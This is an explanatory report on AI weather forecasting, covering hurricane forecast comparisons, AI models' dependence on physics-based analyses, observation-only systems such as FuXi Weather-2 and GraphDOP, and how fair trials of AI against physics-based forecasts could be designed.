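In a preliminary analysis of 13 named storms by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, reported by TechSpot, Google's five-day track forecasts were off by 165 nautical miles (306 kilometres) on average, compared with 360 (667 kilometres) for the GFS. This is a large gap, but the GFS is a weaker benchmark than the official forecast or the ECMWF ensemble.

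Google's model still led on track in 2026. In the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific up to 6 September, its track forecasts were better than those of any other publicly available model and better than the official forecast (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). On intensity, it only matched the official forecast, and HCCA was best (Local 10, 2026, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*). Its lead on intensity was smaller than in 2025, perhaps because the storms were different. The Hurricane Center has also used Google's model in its own forecasts since 2025, so the official forecast now includes some of the model's skill.

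Lowry, a hurricane specialist who formerly advised the Hurricane Center, took these figures from James Franklin, one of its former branch chiefs. Franklin also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, but the official forecasts are public and the scoring method is well established, which leaves little room for bias. The figures are preliminary, however, and the Albany study is the better guide to the model's faults.

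### Hurricane Isaias and the differences between AI models

Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 hurricane. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models had at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. Physics-based ensembles favoured a weaker, slower storm further west, while the AI models favoured a stronger, faster one near coastal Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

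*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a comparison by HurriLab, a weather technology company. The comparison uses the fair energy score, which extends the CRPS from single numbers to positions on a map. Lower scores are better. A tight group of ensemble members 300 kilometres too far west scores nearly 300, while a wider group with some members near the storm scores lower.

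The Google models had the best scores at every lead time. The AIFS ensemble came next, followed by AIGEFS, NOAA's AI ensemble. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and NOAA's GEFS were far behind, with track errors more than twice their five-year average. They also forecast the storm's landfall at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, Google's model forecast the landfall time, which evacuation decisions depend on, to within a few hours.

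One hurricane isn't enough to rank models, because all the forecasts for it covered the same weather pattern, and a physics-based ensemble may do better on the next storm. Isaias is useful mainly as an example of the season's wider results. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, led the Hurricane Center's adoption of AI models and is another co-author of the *Nature* paper, so this comparison isn't independent of Google's project either.

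The gap between the AI models suggests that training on storm records helps, and in Google's experiments these records improved forecasts of both track and strength. The AIFS and AIGEFS learned mainly from analyses, and both forecast tracks well, which requires only the large-scale weather. In general use, ECMWF and NOAA each found that their AI models forecast cyclone track better than strength. But Google's model also differs from the others in size, training schedule and ensemble method, which could contribute to the gap.

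### Do the storms have a realistic structure?

The damage a cyclone does also depends on how its winds are arranged around the centre. In a real storm, wind and pressure are closely linked. Above the layer of air that friction slows, the two roughly satisfy

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\frac{dp}{dr}=\frac{v^2}{r}+fv$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $r$ the distance from the centre, $v$ the wind speed, $\rho$ the density of the air and $f$ the effect of the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres per second 30 kilometres from the centre, the pressure must rise by about 1 hectopascal for every kilometre outwards. A physics-based model comes close to this balance because it solves the equations of motion. A neural network can predict a plausible pressure and a plausible wind that don't belong together.

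Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study of storms in Aurora and Pangu-Weather. Aurora's storms had a range of strengths close to that in ERA5, while Pangu-Weather had larger errors for the most intense ones. The researchers mainly warned that the wind fields inside the storms could be physically unrealistic. They also noted that ERA5 underestimates cyclones' peak strength, so a model can match ERA5 and still make storms too weak. Gomez and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring against IBTrACS.

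The Rice results don't apply directly to WeatherNext Cyclones, which predicts a storm's highest wind speed and the extent of its strong winds as separate numbers and doesn't produce a wind field near the core. When a referee asked how the developers had turned those numbers into the continuous wind map in the paper, they replied that the map was only an illustration.

Storm surge forecasts need more detail, especially the distance from the storm's centre to its strongest winds, which affects how much water the storm pushes ashore. The developers tested their model's forecasts of this distance for 2023 and 2024 after a referee asked about it. The model beat HAFS and the ECMWF ensemble at every lead time, but the developers left the result out of the main paper because they had few measurements and doubted their quality. Another referee noted that rainfall still needed work. HAFS calculates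 the whole storm, including its rain and its winds at every height. Forecasters who need those details can't yet get them from the AI model's cyclone output.

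## Could AI forecasting run without physics-based models?

Most AI weather models in daily use get their starting state from physics-based systems, so they could not make new forecasts if those systems stopped. A few experimental systems start from raw observations instead, and one at ECMWF was also trained without a reanalysis. These experimental systems already forecast well near the ground, but the best of them still trail ECMWF's physics-based system higher in the atmosphere.

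### What AI models take from physics-based systems

AI models depend most heavily on physics for their training data. At any moment, most of the atmosphere has no instrument in it, and a reanalysis fills the gaps with a physics-based model. Suppose two buoys 100 kilometres apart in the mid-latitudes differ in pressure by 1 hectopascal, and nothing nearby measures the wind. Above the layer of air that friction slows, the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly balance, so the wind across the line between the buoys is roughly

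$$v=\frac{1}{\rho f}\,\frac{\Delta p}{\Delta x}=\frac{100}{1.2\times 10^{-4}\times 100{,}000}\approx 8\text{ metres per second}$$

where the air density $\rho$ is 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and the rotation term $f$ is $10^{-4}$ per second. Assimilation can therefore supply a wind that nobody measured. *Learning from nature* (2025), a paper on ECMWF's observation-based research, explains that AI models pick up such relationships from the reanalysis without anyone programming them in.

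Most AI models, including the AIFS, also need a physics-based analysis to start each forecast. ECMWF states that it used no observations to train AIFS ENS v2. WeatherNext 3 uses fresh satellite images but still needs ECMWF's output. At 14:00 Universal Time, for example, the newest available analysis is from 06:00. The model therefore starts from the IFS's two-hour forecast for 08:00 and adds satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00, the latest available.

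WeatherNext 3 also needed physics-based data, even with observations added to its training data. When Rasp and colleagues trained it on weather station data, its temperatures were badly wrong in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They fixed this by adding 2,000 artificial stations at random places every hour, with readings copied from ERA5 or recent IFS output. This did not reduce accuracy at real stations left out of training.

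The third use of physics-based data, as the reference for scoring, is the easiest to replace, because researchers can score forecasts against observations.

### What happened when ECMWF changed the IFS

ECMWF introduced Cycle 50r1 of the IFS in May 2026. The new version represents snow on sea ice better, and its data assimilation now includes a three-dimensional ocean and sea ice. Sea-surface temperature data can reach the analysis up to 69 hours sooner than before, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026).

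An improved analysis can worsen the forecasts of an AI model trained on the old one. Suppose the old analyses put the winter air over a patch of Arctic ice at −25 degrees, and the new ones, which account for insulating snow on the ice, put it at −30. A network trained only on the old analyses will tend to warm the air back towards −25, so its forecast will be up to 5 degrees too warm when scored against the new analysis.

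This is why the old AIFS did worse on near-surface temperature after the change. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two attempted fixes, both using about five months of trial analyses from the new IFS. The first added a final training stage on the trial data alone. Depending on how fast they let the network change, it either fitted those few months too closely or failed to learn the new behaviour. The second mixed the trial data with the older operational analyses. It worked better, and ECMWF used it for AIFS v2.

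How much the retraining recovered depends on the comparison:

| Forecasts compared | Near-surface temperature |
|---|---|
| AIFS v1 from the new analyses, against AIFS v1 from the old ones | Errors up to 20% larger |
| AIFS Single v2 from the new analyses, against v1.1 from the old ones | Errors up to 30% larger in the Arctic, with some loss in the tropics |
| AIFS Single v2 against v1.1, both from the new analyses | v2 better |
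| AIFS ENS v2 against the new IFS, scored with Arctic observations | AIFS generally better |

The 30 percent figure compares two forecasts for January to March 2026, each scored against the analyses it started from. It would include any difference in how predictable the two sets of analyses are, so it doesn't mean that retraining made the model worse. The losses were less evident when scored against observations. Still, Chantry and colleagues conclude that v2 has not fully learned the new temperatures over snow-covered ice. The trial data included only one winter month, December 2024, and ECMWF plans to use more for v3.

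Getting the data is the hard part of this kind of retraining, because ECMWF had to run the new physics-based system over several past months before it went into service. Other developers who start from ECMWF's analyses face the same problem. Google trained the operational WeatherNext 3 on data up to the end of June 2026, including trial analyses from 20 January to 11 May, to include as much data from the new version as possible.

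Smaller changes to the IFS may also reduce the skill of AI models. In October 2025, ECMWF's member states noted a small drop in skill over the previous twelve months in the AIFS and several other AI models. One cause could be that the IFS began using near-surface temperature readings in its main assimilation in November 2024, but less predictable weather that year could also explain the drop.

### Starting from raw observations

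A model that learns from ERA5 and starts from an analysis can correct errors in the physics-based forecast run, but it inherits errors in the starting state. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, a set of slides by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), quotes George Craig's estimate that better starting states could extend useful forecasts by four to five days, and better models by one to two. The estimates cited in *WeatherBench 2* attribute less of the possible improvement to the starting state, but by either estimate much of the remaining improvement has to come from there.

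According to the slides, ERA5's assimilation uses less than 5 percent of the available observations. That figure probably overstates how much information is lost, because neighbouring satellite measurements overlap heavily, but it still gives researchers a reason to feed observations directly into a neural network.

#### Aardvark

Researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere published Aardvark Weather in *Nature* in 2025. It was the first AI system to cover the whole process from observations to local forecasts. One part turns satellite, station, ship and balloon data into a global grid, another moves the grid forward in time, and a third produces forecasts for particular places. The 2024 preprint, *Aardvark weather*, reports that a full forecast takes about one second on four GPUs, whereas ECMWF's high-resolution system needs roughly 1,000 node-hours (an hour on 1,000 large computer nodes) for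 assimilation and forecasting.

The speed comparison overstates Aardvark's advantage because Aardvark uses a 1.5-degree grid, while the IFS computes more than 200 times as many points at each level. According to the preprint, Aardvark beat operational physics-based systems on multiple tasks, which is a weaker claim than beating the best of them on every task.

The *Nature* paper *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* states that a single machine-learning model, Aardvark, can replace the entire numerical weather prediction pipeline. This is true of the daily forecast, because Aardvark needs no analysis from a weather centre. But its gridded part was trained to reproduce ERA5, a reanalysis produced with a physics-based model, so most of what it learned still came from a physics-based system.

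#### FuXi Weather-2

The Chinese system FuXi Weather-2 comes closer to operational quality. It uses data from microwave and infrared satellite instruments, balloons, land stations, ships, buoys and radio occultation, which measures how signals from navigation satellites bend as they pass through the atmosphere. Every six hours, one network combines these data with the system's own six-hour forecast to make an analysis on a quarter-degree grid. A second network then produces the next six-hour forecast, which becomes the first guess for the following cycle.

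The developers started the system on 20 June 2023 from a field of zeros, gave it ten days to settle, and then scored a year of forecasts made without any outside analysis. Its ten-day forecasts had a lower RMSE than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, on 91 percent of 2,760 combinations of quantity and lead time. Its forecasts of the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up stayed useful for 9.75 days, compared with 9.25 for HRES. Across 73 tropical cyclones, its three-day position error was 133 kilometres, compared with 167 for HRES.

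These scores need some discounting:

- The 91 percent comes from scoring each system against its own analysis, and a smooth analysis is easier to predict. Against ERA5, the share falls to 85 percent.
- FuXi Weather-2 reads most observations up to five hours after the nominal start time, and HRES only up to three, so FuXi starts with slightly fresher information.
- Its forecasts are smoother than those of HRES, which helps RMSE and understates extremes.

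The best evidence for the system's analyses comes from commercial radio-occultation measurements that none of the competing systems had used. Below about 9 kilometres, FuXi's analyses were closer to these measurements than ERA5 or the operational analyses of ECMWF and NOAA. Higher up, ECMWF's operational analyses were closer. *FuXiWeather2* suggests that the network needs more upper-air data, such as aircraft reports. Xu and Sun's conference abstract, *FuXi Weather-2* (2026), calls the system "comparable" to HRES on the vast majority of targets, which fits these results better than the 91 percent figure does.

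FuXi Weather-2 still learned mainly from ERA5, but its training score also counted direct measurements:

$$\text{training error}=\text{average miss against ERA5}+\lambda\times\text{average miss against observations}$$

For near-surface quantities, $\lambda$ is 0.2. The first average covers about a million grid cells and the second only the cells that contain an observation, so an observation can outweigh the ERA5 value in the same cell even though $\lambda$ is small. If 10,000 cells have a thermometer, each reading counts about 20 times as much as the ERA5 value (0.2 × 1,036,800 / 10,000). The network could therefore learn to correct ERA5 where there were thermometers, but it had only ERA5 to learn from in the other 99 percent of cells.

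ERA5 also filled gaps in the satellite record. Two Chinese microwave instruments were too new to have data for most of the training period, so the developers used ERA5 and a physical model of radiation to simulate their measurements from June 2018 to June 2022. They did much the same for radio occultation. The simulated data improved the analyses, but they lacked realistic measurement errors, which made these instruments look more valuable than they are.

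#### ECMWF's observation-only forecasts

ECMWF has gone furthest in doing without a reanalysis. *GraphDOP* (2024) introduced a model that learns only from observations. It takes all the observations from a 12-hour window and predicts what the same instruments will measure over the next 12 hours. To predict both a satellite's radiation measurement and a balloon's wind from the same input, the network has to build its own internal description of the weather that connects them. Once trained, it can predict any of these measurements anywhere on the globe, including high-altitude wind in places that have no wind observations.

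In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) tested GraphDOP and the IFS against balloon and station observations for June 2022. Over the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's temperature error near the ground was 1.8 degrees at the start, compared with 2.4 for the IFS, and GraphDOP remained more accurate until day 4. It was more accurate on wind near the ground for all ten days. Higher up, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then GraphDOP's errors grew faster. Its errors were larger in winter, which Boucher and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of snow observations.

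GraphDOP's lead near the ground is less impressive than it looks, because the model trained directly on near-ground readings, while the comparison used raw IFS output on a coarser grid than the operational one. Statistically correcting the IFS output would probably remove much of the gap, as it did for wind in the Debrecen study. The results higher in the atmosphere matter more, because the weather several days ahead depends on the large-scale flow there.

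A prototype now runs every day and delivers its forecast ten minutes after the deadline for incoming observations. Boucher and colleagues list problems that did not come up in tests on past data, such as how the model should handle a failed instrument or a new satellite. ECMWF's newest observation-only system, from 2026, reads two days of observations instead of 12 hours. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* (2026) explains that the system runs several "warm-up" cycles to build a full picture of the atmosphere before forecasting.

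| System | Starts each forecast from | Learned from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS v2 | IFS analysis | ERA5 and IFS analyses | Needs adapting when the IFS changes |
| WeatherNext 3 | IFS analysis or short forecast, plus satellite images | ERA5, IFS output, stations, satellite rain, cyclone records | Still needs IFS output |
| Aardvark | Observations | ERA5 and station readings | Coarse grid |
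| FuXi Weather-2 | Observations and its own last forecast | ERA5, stations, balloons | Upper levels, smooth extremes |
| GraphDOP | Observations | Observations only | Upper levels after a day or so, winter |

Even GraphDOP may not be entirely free of physics-based models. ECMWF's collection of training data includes wind estimates from the movement of clouds in satellite images. The producers of such estimates usually work out a cloud's height by comparing its temperature with a temperature profile from a forecast model. GraphDOP also uses quality-control tools that ECMWF developed for its physics-based assimilation.

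### Is the existing reanalysis enough?

One could argue that AI forecasting no longer needs physics-based models, because ERA5 already exists, the laws of physics won't change, and a network can learn from more than 40 years of past weather. The training of WeatherNext 3, the strongest global AI model in the tests described above, uses ERA5 only for the years up to 2015. New observations could keep a model up to date, as they do for GraphDOP.

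The argument works for a forecast model that receives a finished analysis every day, but not for one that has to process instrument data itself, because the instruments change. Between November 2025 and March 2026, ECMWF replaced one European weather satellite's data with its successor's and began using radio-occultation data from two more satellites. A network can't interpret data from an instrument it wasn't trained on. In the first version of FuXi's system, described in *FuXi Weather* (2024), the developers dealt with changing satellite data by retraining the assimilation network every month on the previous year's observations, with ERA5 as the reference. This method works only as long as someone keeps extending ERA5.

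Climate change makes a fixed reanalysis go out of date more slowly. A decade of warming shifts temperatures by a few tenths of a degree, which is small compared with day-to-day variation, so average scores should suffer little. Extremes are a bigger problem. In July 2025, Türkiye recorded 50.5°C, its first reading above 50°C, and that year the sea around Europe was the warmest on record for the fourth year running. A model whose training data stopped in 2015 would have to extrapolate more often, or rely on examples of similar heat elsewhere.

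ERA5 also contains errors that a newer reanalysis could remove, especially in rain and conditions near the ground. Boucher and colleagues point out that many AI models with different designs have reached about the same skill after training on ERA5, which suggests that the data now limit them more than their designs do. Beucler and colleagues expect ECMWF's next reanalysis, ERA6, to be one of the main sources of near-term progress.

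So the existing reanalysis is enough to train a good forecasting model, but probably not to keep one among the best for decades. A new reanalysis would not have to come from a physics-based system. FuXi's developers have published a year of their own analyses, and ECMWF's slides list a reanalysis, with a question mark, among the possible products of its observation-based system. A model trained on such data would inherit the data's weaknesses at high altitude, and its own analyses might pass further errors on to the next model. No one seems to have tested whether the errors grow or shrink over several generations of models.

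### What would a weather centre lose by switching off its physics-based model?

If ECMWF shut down its physics-based models, it would lose its AI forecasting system, the AIFS, the same day. Boucher and colleagues write that the operational AIFS "still has a hard dependency" on ECMWF's physics-based assimilation. The centre could switch to an observation-based system, but its forecasts at upper levels would be weaker.

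It would also lose detail, because the IFS has a finer grid than the AIFS and 137 levels instead of 14. Many European weather services run regional models that take the weather at their edges from the IFS, and the AIFS's 14 levels every six hours would be a poor substitute. WeatherNext 3 shows that an AI model can produce hourly output on a fine grid near the ground, but it learned that detail from the IFS.

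A physics-based system is also useful when an instrument is new or faulty. Scientists can calculate from the model's atmosphere what a satellite should measure, compare that with its actual measurements, and find a bias within weeks. A neural network first needs a long record from the instrument, or simulated data from a physical model, which FuXi's developers used. Without a physics-based forecast, a centre would also have no independent check on its AI forecast, and would need another institution's model to simulate storms stronger than any on record.

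In principle, a centre could keep most of these benefits at a lower cost by using its physics-based model only for assimilation and leaving the 15-day forecasts to AI. Assimilation needs a physics-based forecast only for the hours between one analysis and the next. The centre would keep the analyses, the checks on instruments and the supply of new training data, but would lose the fine detail several days ahead and the hybrid ensembles that have beaten either kind of model alone.

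ECMWF plans to keep its physics-based system. Its director-general, Florian Pappenberger, writes that the aim of its AI work is "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine the strengths of both. ECMWF has spent 50 years building that system, so it has reasons to defend it, but its researchers are also working on a forecast that needs only observations, which they treat as complementary to the physics-based system. If the observation-only approach falls short, ECMWF could instead add observations to the AIFS, which its researchers say already shows promise.

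## What evidence would settle whether AI can replace physics-based forecasts?

One trial can't settle the question, because "replace" has four meanings and a system could replace physics-based forecasts in one sense but not another. For each meaning, the table gives a test and the results that would count for and against the claim.

| Claim | Test | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
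| AI gives a better average forecast | At least a year of live forecasts from both systems, scored against observations | Lower CRPS than a statistically corrected physics-based ensemble in most regions and seasons | The lead disappears once both forecasts get the same correction |
| AI gives a better forecast in every situation that matters | Several years of dangerous weather and near misses, scored hazard by hazard, plus stress tests | AI is at least as good on every major hazard, with enough cases to rule out a serious loss | The physics-based system is reliably better on one major hazard |
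| AI can run with no physics-based model | An AI system makes its own analyses and forecasts for several years, while instruments come and go | It keeps pace with the best physics-based system | Its accuracy falls until developers retrain it on new physics-based output |
| AI is fit to issue warnings | Two complete weather services work side by side and differ only in their models | The service with AI misses no more disasters, raises no more false alarms and delivers on time | More missed warnings, or late and missing forecasts |

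As of December 2026, nobody seems to have run any of these tests in full. The live comparisons at ECMWF and NOAA come closest to the first test.

### Archive the forecasts before the event

Many AI results come from reforecasts, in which developers run a model today on data from a past date. The model isn't given the outcome, but the developers can look it up and quietly drop a version that did badly. They can't do this if each forecast goes to an outside archive before the weather happens. The organisers of a comparison should also announce in advance which scores they will use and how large a difference would matter.

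Hurricane forecasting already works this way. The 2026 track errors that Lowry published came from forecasts the Hurricane Center and its rivals had issued before the storm moved. NOAA posts near-real-time comparisons of AIGFS and the GFS, and the company Brightband ranks AI and physics-based models every day in its *Operational WeatherBench*.

The drawback of a one-year trial is that the developers may have a newer model by the time it ends. The rules could allow upgrades if the developers announce them and keep the old version running alongside the new one for a few months, which would show whether the upgrade helped or the weather just became easier to predict. The trial would then measure how well an organisation forecasts year after year, which matters more to a weather service than the quality of one fixed model.

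Missing forecasts have to count too, because otherwise a system could improve its average by failing to produce forecasts on difficult days. If a system produces no forecast on a stormy morning, the organisers can score its previous one instead.

### Give both systems the same data and the same deadline

In *WP-MIP*, which the World Meteorological Organization supports, all the physics-based models from centres other than ECMWF made better forecasts when they started from ECMWF's analyses instead of their own. For temperature about 5.5 kilometres up, the German model's errors became indistinguishable from those of ECMWF's model, so its earlier deficit came from its starting data.

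Shared starting data can still favour one side. The Canadian and US AI models also improved between days 3 and 7 when they started from ECMWF's analyses. ECMWF's data may be better, but both models had also trained on ECMWF data and may perform best when started from it. A German AI model that trained on a separate dataset could help separate the two explanations, once its forecasts from ECMWF's analyses are available.

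The ranking of AI models can depend on the data used to start and score their forecasts. In *RealBench*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the weather of 2025. When ERA5 was used for both purposes, Microsoft's Aurora ranked seventh of eight at predicting the height of the 500-hectopascal level three days ahead, with an error of about 17 metres. When ECMWF's operational analyses were used instead, Aurora ranked second of seven, with an error of about 13 metres. The two tests may also have used different versions of Aurora, so the change in data may not explain the whole difference.

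Even when both systems have the same deadline, an AI model that reads satellite images directly, as WeatherNext 3 does, can use fresher data than the latest physics-based run. A trial therefore needs to report results without those images, to show which method makes better use of the same data, and with them, to show which system is more useful to a forecaster.

### Score against observations

*MAUSAM* compared AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon with readings from 458 Indian weather stations. Average errors were 15 to 45 percent larger against the stations than against the ERA5 reanalysis. All the models except Aurora had their lowest errors against ERA5, which they had trained on. Aurora, which had trained on more varied data, had its lowest errors against ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts.

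Li and colleagues compared ERA5 with more than 10,000 weather stations in 2025 and found an RMSE of 2.14 degrees for temperature and 1.97 metres per second for wind. A forecast that matched ERA5 perfectly would still have those errors at the stations. Some of the error comes from local effects that the grid can't represent, but the total is large compared with the differences between leading models.

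Testing a model against ERA5 can also hide faults that the model learned from it. For example, ERA5 has a dry bias over the United States. In *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, Pagano and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI model can inherit such a bias unnoticed if ERA5 is also the reference. They used rain readings from US weather stations instead.

Station data need some care, because WeatherNext 3 trains on them and most analyses use them. This is less of a problem in a live trial, where no model can train on tomorrow's reading. A model that has learned how a particular station differs from its surroundings has a real skill that helps people who live nearby, but its accuracy there doesn't show how it would do in a valley with no station. To test that, the organisers would have to withhold some stations' data from every system, as WeatherNext 3's developers did in their own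 test.

Over oceans and in other places with few instruments, the trial would have to allow for uncertainty about what the weather was. Wessel and colleagues did this in their test on record heat by treating disagreements between ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses as random errors in recording whether an extreme had occurred. The uncorrected ranking depended on which dataset was used as the truth, but after the correction the AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble on extremes with either one.

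### Split the results by region, season and severity

A model that forecasts well over the Pacific but badly over the Sahel can still have a good global average score. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes a plan to put more effort into checking forecasts for Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, which global studies often neglect.

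McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, show the value of scoring forecasts separately by severity. Their benchmark covers heatwaves, freezes, severe thunderstorm outbreaks, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers from 2020 to 2024. To limit the forecaster's dilemma, it adds marginal cases, in which heat, cold or thunderstorms came close to an extreme. All the AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast on temperature in the marginal cases. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, only the AIFS beat it on the peak temperature at every lead time. No AI model beat it at every lead time on the event's low, which matters because heatwaves are deadlier when nights are too warm for people to cool down.

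In thunderstorm forecasts for outbreak days, the AI models matched the affected area better than the physics-based model and had fewer false alarms, but on marginal days they generally predicted too much severe weather. Testing only outbreak days would have missed this fault.

Splitting the results into more groups creates more chances of a lucky result. Ten regions, four seasons and five levels of severity make 200 groups. If two systems were equally good, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would find a "significant" difference in about 10 of them. The organisers should name a few groups that matter before the trial and treat any other difference as a hypothesis to test in the next one.

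### Score probabilities as well as averages

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In Rasp and colleagues' WeatherBench 2 tests, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast did best on rain when the score sorted days into dry, light and heavy, and the blurrier forecasts did worse. By RMSE, the order was reversed. Similarly, in *WP-MIP*, the Chinese AI model had the lowest temperature RMSE beyond day 7, but its winds had too little energy even in patterns about 8,000 kilometres across, so its forecasts resembled the average of an ensemble more than real weather.

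Developers train their models on some of these scores, so a trial should include at least one measure that no competitor trained on, such as a river's total flow over ten days.

A fair test of probabilistic forecasts compares ensembles and allows each the same statistical correction. Rasp and colleagues cite studies in which such correction improved the CRPS of physics-based forecasts by up to 20 percent, which is larger than many of the leads AI models have over uncorrected forecasts. AI models may gain less from correction because they learn some of it in training, so either type could score better once both are corrected.

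Calibration is slow to check for rare events. Suppose a system gives a 10 percent chance of flooding on 100 separate occasions. If that probability is right, about 10 floods should follow, but chance alone will often produce anything from 4 to 16. So 100 forecasts are too few to show whether the true probability was 10 or 15 percent.

### How many cases does a trial need?

Suppose two models forecast the same hurricanes, and one is on average 10 kilometres closer to the storm's true position. For each case, the organisers subtract one model's error from the other's. The result might be 20 kilometres in favour of the first model for one storm and 80 kilometres in favour of the second for the next. If these paired differences have a standard deviation of 60 kilometres, the number of independent cases needed is

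$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 60}{10}\right)^2\approx 280$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equally good models to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the 10-kilometre advantage if it exists. With 30 cases, the average difference would have a standard error of 11 kilometres, larger than the advantage.

Forecasts of one storm are not independent. If a model misjudges the winds steering a hurricane on Monday, it will probably misjudge them on Tuesday. Suppose each storm supplies 10 forecasts whose paired differences have a correlation of 0.5. Those forecasts are worth

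$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.5}\approx 1.8$$

independent cases, so the trial needs about 155 storms. At 13 named storms a year, that would take 12 Atlantic seasons. Using storms from every ocean would be much faster, since Li and colleagues found 72 in the last seven months of 2025.

The number of independent cases required falls with the square of the advantage, so a 40-kilometre lead requires only about 18. One season is therefore enough to show that Google's model is far ahead of the GFS, but not to rank two AI models that differ by a few kilometres.

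Sample size also limits comparisons of everyday weather forecasts. *WP-MIP* spaces its 122 forecasts three days apart so that they are close to independent. That many forecasts can detect a mean difference as small as about a quarter of the standard deviation of the paired differences. At that spacing, the six-week comparison of WeatherNext 3 with AIFS ENS v2 would contain only 14 cases, and Rasp and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into its smaller differences. Even a full year covers only one set of slowly changing conditions in the oceans and tropics. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, note that evaluations have covered one or a few years at best, and urge caution about the conclusions drawn from them.

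A small trial can also make a replacement look safe, because ten storms may be too few to show a significant difference even if the AI model is worse. Showing that an AI model is at most 10 kilometres worse also takes about 280 cases by the same standard, if the two models are in fact equally good.

### When a language model already knows the answer

Past weather is a poor test for a language model because the model's training data may contain the outcome. Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage. The other kind of leakage, feature leakage, occurs when the model's input includes information from after the forecast date.

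*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites finance tests in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500, a US share index, to within 1 percent for dates in its training period, but made errors that "explode" for later dates. Daily temperatures in New York are just as public, so a model might also recall them rather than forecast them.

Telling the model to forget later facts doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that a model can avoid mentioning those facts in its reasoning and still score better because of them. Murphy points out that a developer's stated training cutoff doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen later facts, and larger models are at greater risk because they memorise more.

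Searching a model's reasoning for leaked facts is also unreliable. In Murphy's audit, one checking model flagged a question about the weather in Dijon in June 2025 as a leak because the date fell after the cutoff. A second checking model correctly found that the answer contained only general knowledge of the local climate.

A better design compares dates before and after the model's training cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses 1,942 questions that resolved before the cutoffs of all the models it tested and 827 that resolved after them. A weather version would have the same model forecast the same towns in both periods. If its lead over climatology shrinks sharply after the cutoff, much of the earlier lead probably came from memory. The later weather might also have been harder to predict, so the test needs a physics-based forecast for both periods as a check.

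Web search can also leak later information into a test on past dates. Even if the search tool hides pages from after the forecast date, its ranking software may have been trained on later data, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* explains. In a live trial, looking up the official forecast is legitimate, as long as the score counts only what the model adds to it.

### Too many tests on 2020

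Specialised weather models can't read the news, but their developers have worked with the same test year, 2020, for years. Rasp and colleagues chose it for WeatherBench 2 because data were available for many AI models and because it left later years free for independent tests. Much of the later research also used 2020, including Zhang and colleagues' study of records and the tests of Astra. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) introduces a new score for extremes and applies it to the same year and the same three AI models that Zhang and colleagues used.

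Repeated testing on 2020 data can make scores misleading even if the model was never trained on that data. Suppose a team builds 50 equally good versions, and luck moves each one's 2020 score independently by about 1 percent. The best will look about 2.2 percent better than it really is. If the team publishes only that version and others copy its design because of the score, the field drifts towards designs that worked in 2020. WeatherBench 2 provides some reassurance, since the models' relative scores were similar for 2018 and 2020, but that check dates from 2023 and doesn't cover later models.

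Shin's Philadelphia Fed paper, *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, combines two remedies, a log of every version tried and a final test on data that the search never used. Weather has an advantage over most fields here because a full year of new test data arrives annually.

Newer test sets will also lose their value as models train on them. Extreme Weather Bench asks developers to keep 2020 to 2024 out of their training data, but ECMWF trained the first operational AIFS Single on data up to 2022. If that was the version in the benchmark, its good result on the 2021 heatwave came from a year in its training data. WP-MIP uses 2024 and expects future training data to overlap with it.

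### Stress tests

A year of live forecasts may contain no record storm or satellite failure. Stress tests simulate such events on purpose, and the physics-based system has to be tested under the same conditions because it can fail too.

The cleanest way to test how AI models handle unseen extremes is to remove such events from the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with strong tropical cyclones. Organisers could also invent new extremes. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model that lets a computer trace how each part of the starting state affects the outcome. They made small changes to the conditions before Hurricane Fiona of 2022 until the model produced a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. The invented storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, though the model was too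 coarse to represent the hurricane's core. Because no observations exist for an invented storm, such cases can show that a forecast is implausible, but not which of two plausible forecasts is right.

Researchers test the loss of a satellite by rerunning past forecasts without its data. *FuXiWeather2* reports that removing any satellite instrument generally made the AI system's analyses worse. A version trained partly on simulated measurements lost more accuracy when radio occultation or the Chinese microwave instruments were removed, so better training had also made it more dependent on them. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) gives a good design for this kind of test. It compares runs with and without each type of observation on 24 start dates, using the same random numbers in both so that chance doesn't obscure the effect. In a replacement trial, developers shouldn't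 know in advance which instrument will fail.

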